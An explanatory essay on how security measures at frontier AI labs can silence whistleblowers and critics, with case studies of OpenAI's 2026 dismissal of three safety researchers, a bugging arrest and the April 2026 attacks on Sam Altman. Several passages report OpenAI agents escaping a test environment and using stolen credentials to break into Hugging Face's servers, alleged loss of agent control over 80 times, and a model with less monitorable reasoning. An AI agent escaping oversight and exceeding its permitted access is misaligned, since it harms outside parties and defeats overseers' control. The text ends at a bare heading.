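# How security measures at AI labs can silence critics and whistleblowers

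## Security threats to AI labs, and how protection can silence people

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Their security departments guard against spies, thieves, leakers and violent attackers. Those departments also have power over people who pose none of these threats, including employees who want to report that a model is dangerous and outsiders who criticise the company.

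Two events at OpenAI illustrate both the security threat and the risk that protecting against it will silence people. On 30 September 2026, the company's security staff found a recorder hidden in a conference room that executives used. The next day, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe, as Curi reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). No published evidence connects the two events. But a researcher who thinks a model is unsafe and has documents to support her view has to guess which rules the company would apply to her if she showed the documents to a regulator.

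### What the labs protect, and from whom

A lab's most valuable possession is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it, and without the filters and account checks the lab relies on to control how it is used. The lab's designs, including source code, training methods and the results of failed experiments, are the next most valuable. They are easier to take out of a building than weights because a person can carry them out in memory. Labs also protect their staff and offices, more anxiously since April 2026, when a man who had written about AI's risk to humanity allegedly firebombed the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged*, 2026).

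Insiders have stolen from technology companies before. In 2024 a federal grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, on four counts of stealing AI trade secrets while he secretly worked for two Chinese companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A jury convicted him in January 2026. In an earlier case, two Twitter employees gave Saudi officials private data about users, including dissidents and critics of the Saudi government, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. A jury convicted one of the employees in 2022. Tighter controls on Twitter's staff would have protected people who were speaking out, which is a good reason not to treat every security measure as a threat to free speech.

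The most serious recent accusation against an employee of a frontier lab is that an OpenAI engineer planted a secret recorder at the company. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account. A team sweeping OpenAI's rooms for bugs found the device in a USB port behind a television, hidden with a small piece of toilet paper. OpenAI called the FBI, studied the device with its own AI models and concluded that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, had planted it. The company restricted his access to systems and offices, put him on leave, and agreed the date of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, the day OpenAI dismissed him.

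Much of the evidence came from records that offices routinely keep. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to enter it, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room, which filmed him looking behind the television. Investigators also had the questions he had asked a workplace "productivity tool" about meeting rooms, calendars and the whereabouts of executives. These records helped identify a suspected eavesdropper, but a company could use the same kinds of records to find out which employee had looked up a regulator's address or walked into the legal department on a given afternoon.

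Prosecutors charged Alfozan with a single count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and he pleaded not guilty. Officials described the case in broader terms. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said it showed why winning the "super intelligence race" mattered to national security, and the US Attorney spoke of people who seek to steal American technology. In court, prosecutors pointed to frequent WhatsApp contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, as Constantin reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026), and to one-way tickets for Alfozan's family that the Saudi government had first paid for and a Saudi military officer had later rebooked. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), Alfozan's lawyer answered that the officer was a brother-in-law of Alfozan's wife and that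 she had left because of a visa problem.

On 24 November Judge Alex Tse granted Alfozan bail of $1 million, with an ankle monitor. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Tse had earlier thought Alfozan likely to flee and had called the Saudi consulate's offer to pay any bail "problematic", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The trial begins on 20 January 2027. The FBI is still exploring the possibility of espionage, and OpenAI has found no sign that Alfozan took weights, source code or customer data.

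The criminal complaint contains no explanation of why Alfozan wanted the recordings, and prosecutors do not need one. The federal law against secret interception has no exception for good motives, so an employee who bugged a meeting to document a danger would face the same charge. Nobody has suggested that Alfozan was doing this, but his case shows a limit on whistleblowing, since some ways of gathering evidence are crimes regardless of what the evidence shows.

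In the other large incident that month, Cathedral, an outside security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic that its AI agents had found ways into the lab's internal systems in under 12 hours. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agents got in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, after several days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, and said that Cathedral had not touched weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude, its AI model. In a statement quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic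 in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), a spokesperson said that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security holes if they follow its rules. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking those rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and of overstating what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Washington Post. He judged the problem real and said Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's summary in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

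Neither company is a neutral source. Cathedral sells security to the government, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Still, a lab that writes the rules for outside testers is also the first to judge whether a tester who embarrasses it has broken them. Cathedral's access matters to dissenters as well as to the company, because the chat messages and personnel systems it reached are likely to contain worried employees' complaints.

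### The usual measures

The standard advice on protecting weights comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) describes 38 ways an attacker could steal a model, including bribing or blackmailing staff and placing an agent in a job at the lab. It advises labs to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, give fewer people access to them, harden the software staff use to work with them, hire outside teams to attempt break-ins, and set up insider threat programmes.

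Most of the measures on this list restrict access to a file, which hinders a whistleblower very little. Someone who wants to report that a lab skipped a safety test needs the test records or her own testimony, not a copy of the weights. The insider threat programme is different because it is aimed at the staff themselves.

Labs now describe measures of both kinds. When Anthropic activated a stricter security standard in May 2025, it listed more than 100 controls, including requiring two people to approve access to model weights and capping how fast data can leave its secure systems. It said the standard did not aim to stop the most sophisticated insiders. According to a Financial Times report cited in Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, OpenAI installed fingerprint scanners in 2025 and blocked its computers from the internet unless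 someone approved a connection. It also limited which employees could know about a sensitive project and where they could discuss it, a practice it calls "information tenting". OpenAI said that Chinese rivals had targeted it. Wilkins suspected that OpenAI was just as worried about Meta, which was then hiring away its researchers with enormous bonuses.

That doubt matters because a company that fears a competitor will want to keep much more secret than one that fears the theft of a model. Need-to-know rules like OpenAI's also affect reporting, whatever the motive behind them. They reduce the number of people who learn of a danger, and they make leaks easier to trace. If a newspaper reports a failed test that only nine people knew about, the company has only nine people to suspect.

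Other common measures are less directly related to protecting the weights. Labs can monitor their staff's laptops and messages, and investigate leaks by comparing who opened a document with what a journalist published. Confidentiality agreements require employees to keep secrets, and non-disparagement agreements also restrict opinions, because the people who sign them promise not to criticise the company. Security teams carry out threat monitoring, which means gathering information about people or events outside the company that might endanger staff or sites, and they report some of those people to the police. Lawyers can sue, or serve subpoenas that legally require people who are not parties to the lawsuit to hand over documents or testify.

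The pressure to do more is growing. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams and outside auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Earlier that month Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let independent organisations that test models or review safety practices work inside their systems. These outside evaluators will presumably come under some of the same monitoring and secrecy rules as the staff.

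### Insider threat programmes and the order of 2011

An insider threat programme is a set of rules, monitoring and investigations meant to catch staff who steal, leak or sabotage. The American model dates from 7 October 2011, when President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, the year after the army analyst Chelsea Manning passed hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks. Obama required every agency that used classified computer networks to run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and he created a task force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to set standards. The standards, issued in November 2012, required each agency to name a senior official in charge, monitor what users did on classified networks, combine security, personnel and counterintelligence records, and train employees to recognise and report suspicious behaviour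 in colleagues. In 2016 the Defense Department required contractors with security clearances to set up programmes too.

Under the order's safeguard for whistleblowers, the bodies it created and the activities it directs "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower statutes protect. The ban on detecting disclosures is the strongest of the three. An agency that respected it would neither punish an employee who went lawfully to an inspector general nor try to find out who it was.

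In practice, agencies applied the order more loosely. In June 2013 Marisa Taylor and Jonathan Landay of the newspaper group McClatchy reported that the programmes had spread to departments far from intelligence work, including Education and Agriculture, and that broad definitions of an insider threat let agencies pursue conduct other than leaks of classified material. A Pentagon strategy paper they obtained equated leaking with aiding the country's enemies. The safeguard also covers only government employees and contractors whose disclosures some other law already protects. A private lab that sets up its own insider threat programme adopts the monitoring, but the order does not require it to adopt the safeguard.

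### How a security measure silences people

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned about inside an organisation, and the law protects only some whistleblowers. Retaliation means punishing someone for raising a concern, for example by dismissing them. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or reporting because they fear the consequences. If a camera deters an engineer from stealing a model's weights, that is not a chilling effect, because the theft is unlawful.

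Direct punishment is the easiest way of silencing people to recognise, but often the hardest to judge. An employee who sends a regulator an internal document may be a whistleblower and may also have broken a confidentiality rule. Her employer can then give an accurate reason for dismissing her that leaves out why she acted. Colleagues who hear only that she "mishandled information" cannot tell whether she was punished for carelessness or for what she disclosed. Outsiders face other penalties, such as a lawsuit or the loss of access to a lab's models.

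Staff who know that the company stores their messages may stop writing down doubts, even if no one reads the archive or punishes them. Courts have given this kind of harm little weight by itself. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that people who felt deterred from speaking freely by the Army's surveillance of civilian politics could not sue without showing a more specific injury.

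People also fall silent when they no longer have anyone they can tell without exposing themselves. A reporting hotline is of little use if the office that answers it also investigates leaks. The silence affects journalists, evaluators and campaign groups too, because they depend on insiders willing to talk to them.

Cost deters mostly outsiders, especially small ones. A nonprofit with five staff that receives a subpoena must pay a lawyer and search its files even if it did nothing wrong, and it may decide that another critical report is not worth the trouble. Employees also have money at stake, because much of their pay may be in company shares.

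Some lab employees still speak out despite these measures. Curi describes researchers who criticise company strategy openly on X, and more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition for slower development. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. But these are some of the most sought-after scientists in the world, and their employers need to keep them. A contractor, a junior security analyst or an engineer whose visa depends on the job has much less protection, and news reports don't cover people who decide to say nothing.

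Insiders and outside critics need separate treatment because labs have different security reasons to watch them. Employees have access to a lab's secrets and have agreed to keep them, so the lab has good reason to monitor how they handle weights and designs. A critic who has never had access to either owes the lab no secrecy, and the security case for watching her depends mostly on whether she threatens violence.

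An executive may use a leak inquiry to get rid of a troublesome researcher, or may run an honest one that frightens the whole department. Either way, a researcher who then keeps her doubts to herself has been silenced, but the remedy depends on the executive's intention. If he is using the inquiry to get rid of her, she needs a court or regulator that can examine whether the stated reason is the real one. An executive running an honest inquiry might well agree to narrow it and accept a reporting channel that his investigators cannot see into, if someone pointed out the damage.

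## OpenAI and its own safety researchers, 2024 to 2026

The three people OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026 worked on safety, and the company had quarrelled with its safety staff over secrecy before. In the spring of 2024, outsiders learned what OpenAI made departing employees sign, and that it had fired a researcher who had warned its board about spies.

### The exit agreements

Like many startups, OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vested, or became their own, over several years of work. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and forbade them to tell anyone it existed. If they refused, or signed and later criticised the company, they could lose all their vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

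Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, had resigned that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as its systems approached human abilities. He refused to sign the agreement and expected to lose equity that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to discuss the agreement. Everyone who signed had also promised to keep it secret, so outsiders could learn of it only from someone willing to give up the money or break the promise.

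Altman wrote on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that it embarrassed him. A few days later Vox published company documents that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. They carried Altman's signature, which does not prove that he had read the clause. Vox also published messages in which the company gave leaving employees seven days to sign. OpenAI then released former employees from the non-disparagement terms, unless both sides had made the promise, and said it would drop the terms from its exit papers.

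OpenAI's defence that it had never used the clause may well be true, but it is a weak one, because a former employee who had signed could not know whether the company would enforce the agreement and would have risked most of her savings by breaking it. OpenAI could also apply pressure more quietly. Its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so former staff can normally sell them only when the company arranges a sale, and it could exclude a critic from the sale without cancelling any shares. OpenAI later gave assurances on this point as well, though they left some ambiguity.

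In July 2024 a group of US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask about its rules against retaliation, and what channels whistleblowers could use and to whom those channels reported. The Office of Senator Schatz published the letter.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat printed the full text. Kokotajlo signed by name. Six of the OpenAI signatories stayed anonymous, including four who still worked there.

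The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments. They wrote that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They argued that employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except their employer.

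The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to create an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked for a culture of open criticism, within limits that protect trade secrets. Their most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Companies can object that the employee herself would decide when the other channels had failed, and that a lab cannot take back a design once it is published. The signatories partly met this objection by agreeing that staff should try the anonymous channel first, once an adequate one existed.

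OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by members of its board. Both kept concerns inside the company, whereas the signatories wanted a way to raise them outside it.

Many of the people best placed to raise concerns were leaving at the time. Both leaders of the superalignment team, which worked on how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves, resigned in May. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), only about 16 were still there by August. He thought people were "individually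 giving up" as the company turned towards products. Departures like these leave fewer insiders who can notice a danger, even if nobody threatened the people who left.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, in April 2024. The technology news site The Information reported that the company suspected him of leaking. In June he gave his own account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

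He had written a memo warning that OpenAI did too little to protect its model weights and key methods from foreign spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he shared it with the board. According to his account, as summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, HR then gave him an official warning and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Before OpenAI fired him, interviewers asked him at length about his views on safety and security and about his team's loyalty.

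The alleged leak was a brainstorming document that he had sent to three outside researchers. He said that it was harmless, that he had taken out anything sensitive, and that colleagues often asked outsiders for comments in this way.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. The company disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. This conflicts with his account, in which an incident prompted him to write to the board, so the two sides may have been talking about different events.

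Nobody independent has published a finding on the case, and both accounts could be partly right. Aschenbrenner wanted tighter security than the company had, so his case doesn't fit the usual picture of security staff silencing someone who cares about safety.

### The Hugging Face breach and the warnings before it

Two of the three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 had helped investigate an accident that summer. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks without a person guiding each step, escaped from a testing environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted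 it days later.

Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Both the warning and the reply come from a New York Times report that members of Congress later cited, as described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The full exchange is not public, so it is hard to know how specific the warnings were. But on 29 October OpenAI said it had run new monitoring tools over the records of the breach, and that they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This lends some support to the employees, because it suggests better monitoring could have given the company time to act.

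Nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI punished the pair. They seem to have told management about their concerns, as companies ask worried staff to do, and management put the schedule first. Protection from retaliation would not have changed that outcome. To change it, someone outside the chain of command would have had to hear the warning too.

After the breach, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they had access for six days, which critics thought was too short. Their report appeared in late August, and they called their own investigation "brief".

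Tomek Korbak was the technical point of contact for the investigators. Outside evaluators cannot make sense of a company's records without someone inside who knows the systems and can answer questions. Passing internal information to outsiders was therefore part of Korbak's job. The public does not know what limits OpenAI had set on those conversations, although the argument about his dismissal largely depends on them.

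### The search for a leak

On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, then OpenAI's forthcoming model. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, in ordinary language before they answer. People or monitoring software can read it and sometimes catch a model planning to cheat. Astra reportedly used a design that improved its performance but made the reasoning less visible to humans. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak of design details and tried to trace the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

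Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had started a position paper, with researchers from across the industry, on why chains of thought should stay readable. At OpenAI, Korbak had investigated why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Balesni was working on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible. Wang, who helped lead the company's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), had coined the term "pacing" for slowing down AI development so that safety research can catch up. The July petition for slower development, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, used the term.

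In September, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings, reportedly at the same time, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Investigators often do this so that people cannot warn one another or delete anything. The team then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and found that some of the three had been sending disappearing messages to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. OpenAI suspected them of passing him details of its internal model designs.

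Disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. Someone passing on secrets would use them, but so would many people who don't want a record of their private conversations. Once the messages are gone, neither the company nor the researchers can show whether they contained a secret.

Staff expect a company to monitor its own laptops and workplace chat, but a personal phone may also hold messages to a lawyer, a journalist, a regulator or worried colleagues. It is not publicly known whether the three could have refused the request without losing their jobs. Anyone at OpenAI who learned of the request had a reason to stop using their own phone to seek outside advice.

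The inquiry also seems to have shifted focus. It began with a leak to The Information, but the evidence that has since come out concerns chats with a safety researcher. The three deny being the source of the leak, and OpenAI does not accuse them of it in any of its quoted statements.

### The dismissals, day by day

Thursday 1 October is the best-supported date for the dismissals, though some accounts put them in late September. Free Press Journal gives the 1 October date. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by three advocates for AI whistleblowers, places the dismissals two days after the White House accord of 29 September.

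However, Free Press Journal gets a different part of the order wrong. It reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of the engineer accused of bugging a conference room, but the arrest came eight days after the dismissals.

Korbak has said that on his last day, OpenAI called him into a meeting with its head of safety, who told him the company no longer trusted him. He said a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October without naming anyone, and OpenAI told the paper that it had parted ways with three people for breaking its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) says the Journal later added the three names, citing anonymous sources.

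For the next week, OpenAI's account was the only public one. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that the company appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Nolan thought those fired probably did not qualify for legal whistleblower protection. She also reported Bloomberg's finding that some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which may not be the same as the model designs mentioned in later reports.

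In a memo to staff on Wednesday 7 October, a research leader at OpenAI praised the three researchers' work and denied any retaliation. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on Thursday 8 October with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. Each also posted an explanation on X. OpenAI replied on X on Friday 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the decision had nothing to do with their speaking out.

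The Wall Street Journal made the phone checks and the Signal chats public about two weeks later. Most of the early argument over the dismissals therefore took place without the most specific evidence against the three or the detail most likely to alarm their colleagues.

### What each side says

OpenAI says the three repeatedly broke its rules. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went further than sharing information with an outside evaluation group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The company did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports a similar statement from OpenAI, which did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face breach. However, the phrase "beyond sharing information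 with an outside AI evaluation group" implies that such sharing was part of the case against them, which is awkward for OpenAI.

An employer might say little to the press because a detailed accusation could expose the secrets it wants to protect, and the people it names could sue. But those reasons don't explain why, according to Korbak, the company gave him no details of his alleged offence and put nothing in writing.

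The three tell different stories about what OpenAI told them:

- Korbak says the company told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. His answer is that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says that in his exit call the company complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any. In the letter the three write that he kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before he shared them.
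- Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and by her account its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive "within minutes".

These accounts describe more than one alleged offence. Wang's concerns access to an inbox and has no obvious connection with Signal or Astra. This fits both OpenAI's statement that there were several violations and the researchers' suspicion that the company went looking for reasons to fire them. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni calling the dismissals "pretextual". METR, which presumably knows something about Korbak's conduct, declined to comment to NPR.

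Balesni's defence acknowledges that he shared materials with people outside the company after removing what he judged to be sensitive. A court or an independent reviewer would probably concentrate on this point. The researchers maintain that such sharing was normal practice and that he had support from executives and board members. OpenAI may have judged that the remaining details were still secret, or that he was not entitled to decide what to remove. Aschenbrenner's 2024 dispute also centred on an edited document shared with outside researchers. Two and a half years later, OpenAI and its safety staff evidently still disagreed about what staff could share and with whom.

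In their letter, the three argued that if behaviour that was normal in September is a reason for dismissal in October, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors within the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or narrow auditors' access. OpenAI said that it agreed with the recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluators.

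Koch and two co-authors saw hypocrisy in this. On 12 September Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators employee-like access, and less than three weeks later the company dismissed the man who had dealt with one. Their criticism is fair about the signal OpenAI sent. It proves less about the dismissals themselves, because a company can open its records to an evaluator under agreed terms and still forbid employees to send that evaluator whatever they choose. Without seeing the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether material was shared under them or outside them.

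### Was it about readable reasoning?

Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before the company's short-term interests. They had campaigned inside OpenAI for AI reasoning that people can read, and the company was about to release a model that was harder to monitor. All three had also called for slower development or highlighted safety concerns on X in September.

No published evidence shows that this advocacy caused the dismissals, and some facts suggest that it did not. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had himself co-written a paper on monitoring AI reasoning. Nearly 400 of the researchers' colleagues signed the petition for pacing, and no report suggests that the company dismissed them for it.

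A leak inquiry could have led to the same three people even if nobody wanted to punish them. Investigators looking for the source of an article about Astra's reasoning would start with employees who understood the design, worried about it and knew people at outside safety organisations. Safety researchers fit that description best. Even if OpenAI is telling the truth when it denies firing anyone for raising concerns, its staff may now raise fewer of them.

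There is still little evidence that what happened to the three will silence their former colleagues. The three write that those colleagues have become afraid to speak, and Wang says people inside OpenAI have heard vague rumours meant to discredit them. Both claims come from people with a grievance, and frightened employees rarely give interviews. Wang thinks her colleagues learned that "you could be next, without being told why." To avoid giving that impression, OpenAI could have told the three in writing which rules they had broken.

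### Congress and California

On 29 October Casar and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Altman to express concern that OpenAI had fired "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise that the company would not dismiss staff who share safety information. They also sent eleven sets of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

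The lawmakers also raised the two employees' warnings about monitoring. Casar had written to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach earlier in the summer, but the company's reply of 31 August did not mention the warnings, and Congress learned from a newspaper that employees had foreseen the problem. The omission is probably the strongest point in the October letter, because it doesn't depend on who is right about the dismissals.

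OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models, and the lawmakers wanted the pause to last until independent oversight was in place. They asked for answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by then. The twenty lawmakers could not compel one, because members of the minority party cannot issue a subpoena on their own.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does have that power. He served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in early October and sued the company in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the breach to an internal culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of "safety and accountability". Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, continued tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and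 ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped.

These allegations are made on "information and belief", meaning the plaintiff has reason to think they are true but has not yet proved them. They match the answer executives reportedly gave the two employees, but the lawsuit was filed after that story appeared, so it may not independently confirm it. Bonta also quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control over AI.

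Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. He says it answered his subpoenas with mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If this is accurate, even a state prosecutor with subpoena power cannot easily find out what happened in those tests without help from someone who was there. The employees who could help him have just seen OpenAI dismiss two of the people who worked on its best-known incident.

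## Monitoring of threats and protests after the attacks of April 2026

With outside critics, unlike the researchers OpenAI dismissed, a lab's main security worry is violence. In April 2026 that danger became much less hypothetical.

### The attacks

At about 4 a.m. on Friday 10 April, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, set fire to an outside gate and ran off. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters three miles away. The Associated Press reported in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) that he had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Neither attack injured anyone.

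Police found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document on the suspect. Part of the document was titled "Your Last Warning", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). In it he allegedly called for killing AI chief executives and their investors, listed names and addresses, and admitted trying to kill Altman. He emailed a version to his former college that day.

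Two days later, at about 1:40 a.m. on Sunday, someone fired a gun from a car near Altman's home. Fortune (2026) wrote that two people had allegedly shot at the house, but that it was unclear whether they were targeting Altman. Police arrested a 25-year-old and a 23-year-old, seized three guns and booked both for negligent discharge of a firearm, which doesn't require aiming at a person. OpenAI said the shooting had nothing to do with Altman, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026). Police had not said whether the home was the target, so it is doubtful that this was a second attack.

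On 15 April a man got into Anthropic's lobby by following an employee who had swiped a badge. He showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it, said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The Wall Street Journal found the incident in company or police records, and The Currency republished the opening of the Journal's article. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest, according to a longer extract in the forum post *Public AI Blow Back*. The man may have been making a threat, passing on a real one or suffering from a delusion.

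OpenAI had already told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place in November 2025, after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, had threatened to go to its offices and "murder people". Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. The councillor found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat.

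### The prosecution

California prosecutors have charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard at the house. Those charges carry between 19 years and life in prison. Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten.

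His lawyers said he was having an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). The judge considered him a danger to the public and kept him in custody. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. By June police thought he might have had help and were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). A housekeeper had also found a gun in a room registered to him.

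On 8 July the court heard that the defendant has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, which is treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. His public defender said the defence was not pursuing it for now (Rodríguez, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. There seems to have been little news of the case since.

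The US Attorney, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attacks as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press left out that condition when it quoted him. Federal law defines domestic terrorism as dangerous crimes committed for such purposes, so other critics of AI do not meet the definition by campaigning to change policy, however alarming their language.

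### Who took the blame

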